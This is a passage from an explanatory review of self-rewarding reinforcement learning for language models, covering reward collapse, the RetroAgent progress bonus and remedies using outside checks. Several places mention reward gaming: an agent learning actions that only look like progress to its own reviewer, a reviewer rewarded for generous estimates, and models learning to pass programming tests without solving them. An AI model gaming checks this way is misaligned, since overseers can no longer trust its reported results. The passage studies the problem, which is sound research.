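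Confidence rewards fail in other ways. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five self-given rewards, tuning each separately. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each additional token lowers that probability. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35, and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003. Rewards for low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Training deteriorated more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty rewards. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

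Several of their other results bear on how long such training can continue:

- **Samples per vote.** With 32 samples, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With 8 or fewer it lasted for a full pass through the data.
- **Number of questions.** Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse.
- **The model.** Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. A version of the Qwen model that had first learned from another model's worked solutions did not collapse in the same run.

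The second result helps explain the success of TTRL, which trains on small benchmarks. With few questions, the model soon answers each one consistently and has no more reward to gain. This happens before it finds a single answer that would earn the reward on every question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) confirms that results depend heavily on the model. Under prolonged training, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable when the reward was based on majority voting, and even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty. He et al. found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on verified answers, so a short training run without verified answers can help a developer choose which model to train.

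### An agent's judgement of its own progress

A self-given reward can also supplement a real one. In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model acts in games and simulated tasks such as shopping on a website. After each attempt, it reviews what it did and estimates the fraction φ of the task that it completed. It then receives the task reward plus a bonus of

max(φ − Φ, 0)

where Φ is the highest average success rate that any earlier group of attempts at the same task has achieved. Suppose the best group so far bought the right item in two of eight attempts, so Φ = 0.25. If the agent finds the right product but orders the wrong colour, it might estimate φ = 0.6 and earn a bonus of 0.35. Once six of eight attempts succeed, Φ rises to 0.75 and the same mistake earns nothing.

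The agent therefore can't keep earning a bonus for partial progress on a task it has learned to do. It could keep earning the bonus on a task it never completes, because Φ then stays at 0.

The estimate is also tied to real results. In one version, the model writes its review after being told whether the attempt succeeded. In another, it is rewarded for predicting the outcome correctly. Neither version has the flaw of the Selfgrade condition, which rewarded the reviewer for generous estimates. But the check covers only success or failure, not the fraction φ, and the agent could still learn to act in ways that only look like progress to the reviewer.

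Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on the shopping task with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 66.9% |
| Task reward with discounting | 74.7% |
| The same, with a bonus based on actual success | 75.0% |
| The same, with a bonus based on estimated progress | 79.7% |
| Full system, with trained reviews and written lessons from past attempts | 82.3% |

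More than half of the improvement from 66.9 to 79.7 came from discounting, which does not involve self-assessment. The agent's own estimates added about five points, but the size of that effect is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs, with standard deviations of up to about three points. The full system also raised success on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 11.2 to 38.3 per cent, though the lessons and discounting contributed there too.

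Without training, the reviewer became steadily less accurate as the agent improved. When the researchers rewarded it for correctly predicting success, its accuracy dipped early in training but recovered and then kept rising.

### Whether the reward needs an outside check

Defenders of self-given rewards can point out that the reward improves with the model. Zuo and colleagues argue that better answers produce better votes, which produce better answers, and they found that the accuracy of answers and votes rose together during training. Wilson and colleagues add that wrong votes don't necessarily steer a model wrong. Their evidence covers the early steps of training, so it doesn't conflict with collapse after several hundred steps. They also found that, over the nine steps they checked, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

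Critics argue that a confidently wrong model produces the same pattern of votes as a confidently right one, so no calculation on the votes can tell them apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. The reward is tied to the task only through the knowledge the model brings from earlier training, and nothing in the reward restores that connection once further training has weakened it.

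Some remedies make the vote harder to exploit without adding outside information. *Co-rewarding* also asks each question in different words, so an answer has to stay the same when the question is rephrased. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if it meets strict criteria, and otherwise relies more on ruling answers out. Wang and colleagues make smaller changes when the vote is split, and their method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 tests. None of these methods would catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

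Another remedy is to stop the labels from changing. Shafayat and colleagues took all their votes from the original model before training began. The model could then no longer change the labels by changing its answers, so training became much more stable. Accuracy was comparable. Wilson and colleagues found fixed labels nearly as accurate as fresh ones but much less effective at moving the model in the direction that verified answers would.

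A small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop training a model on its own rewards. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on every other test was then close to its best. The model still learned from its own rewards, and they used the known answers only to evaluate it. Stopping early limits the harm from further training but can't raise accuracy above the peak.

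Going further requires including the outside check in the reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before counting the votes, so that training doesn't reinforce a common mistake in every round. A study by He and colleagues used a task where checking is much easier than solving. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value, then check its own expression. The accuracy of these checks fell around step 200, as the model produced wrong expressions that passed its own checks, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the model trained to follow instructions improved from just above 60 per cent to over 80. The base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, so even easy checks depended on the prompt.

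He and colleagues expect programs and proof checkers to scale even better, because they don't become less reliable as the model improves. That is true of a proof checker if the theorem is stated correctly. But a stronger model may find more ways to pass a fixed set of programming tests without solving the problem, as Anthropic's models did when they learned to cheat.
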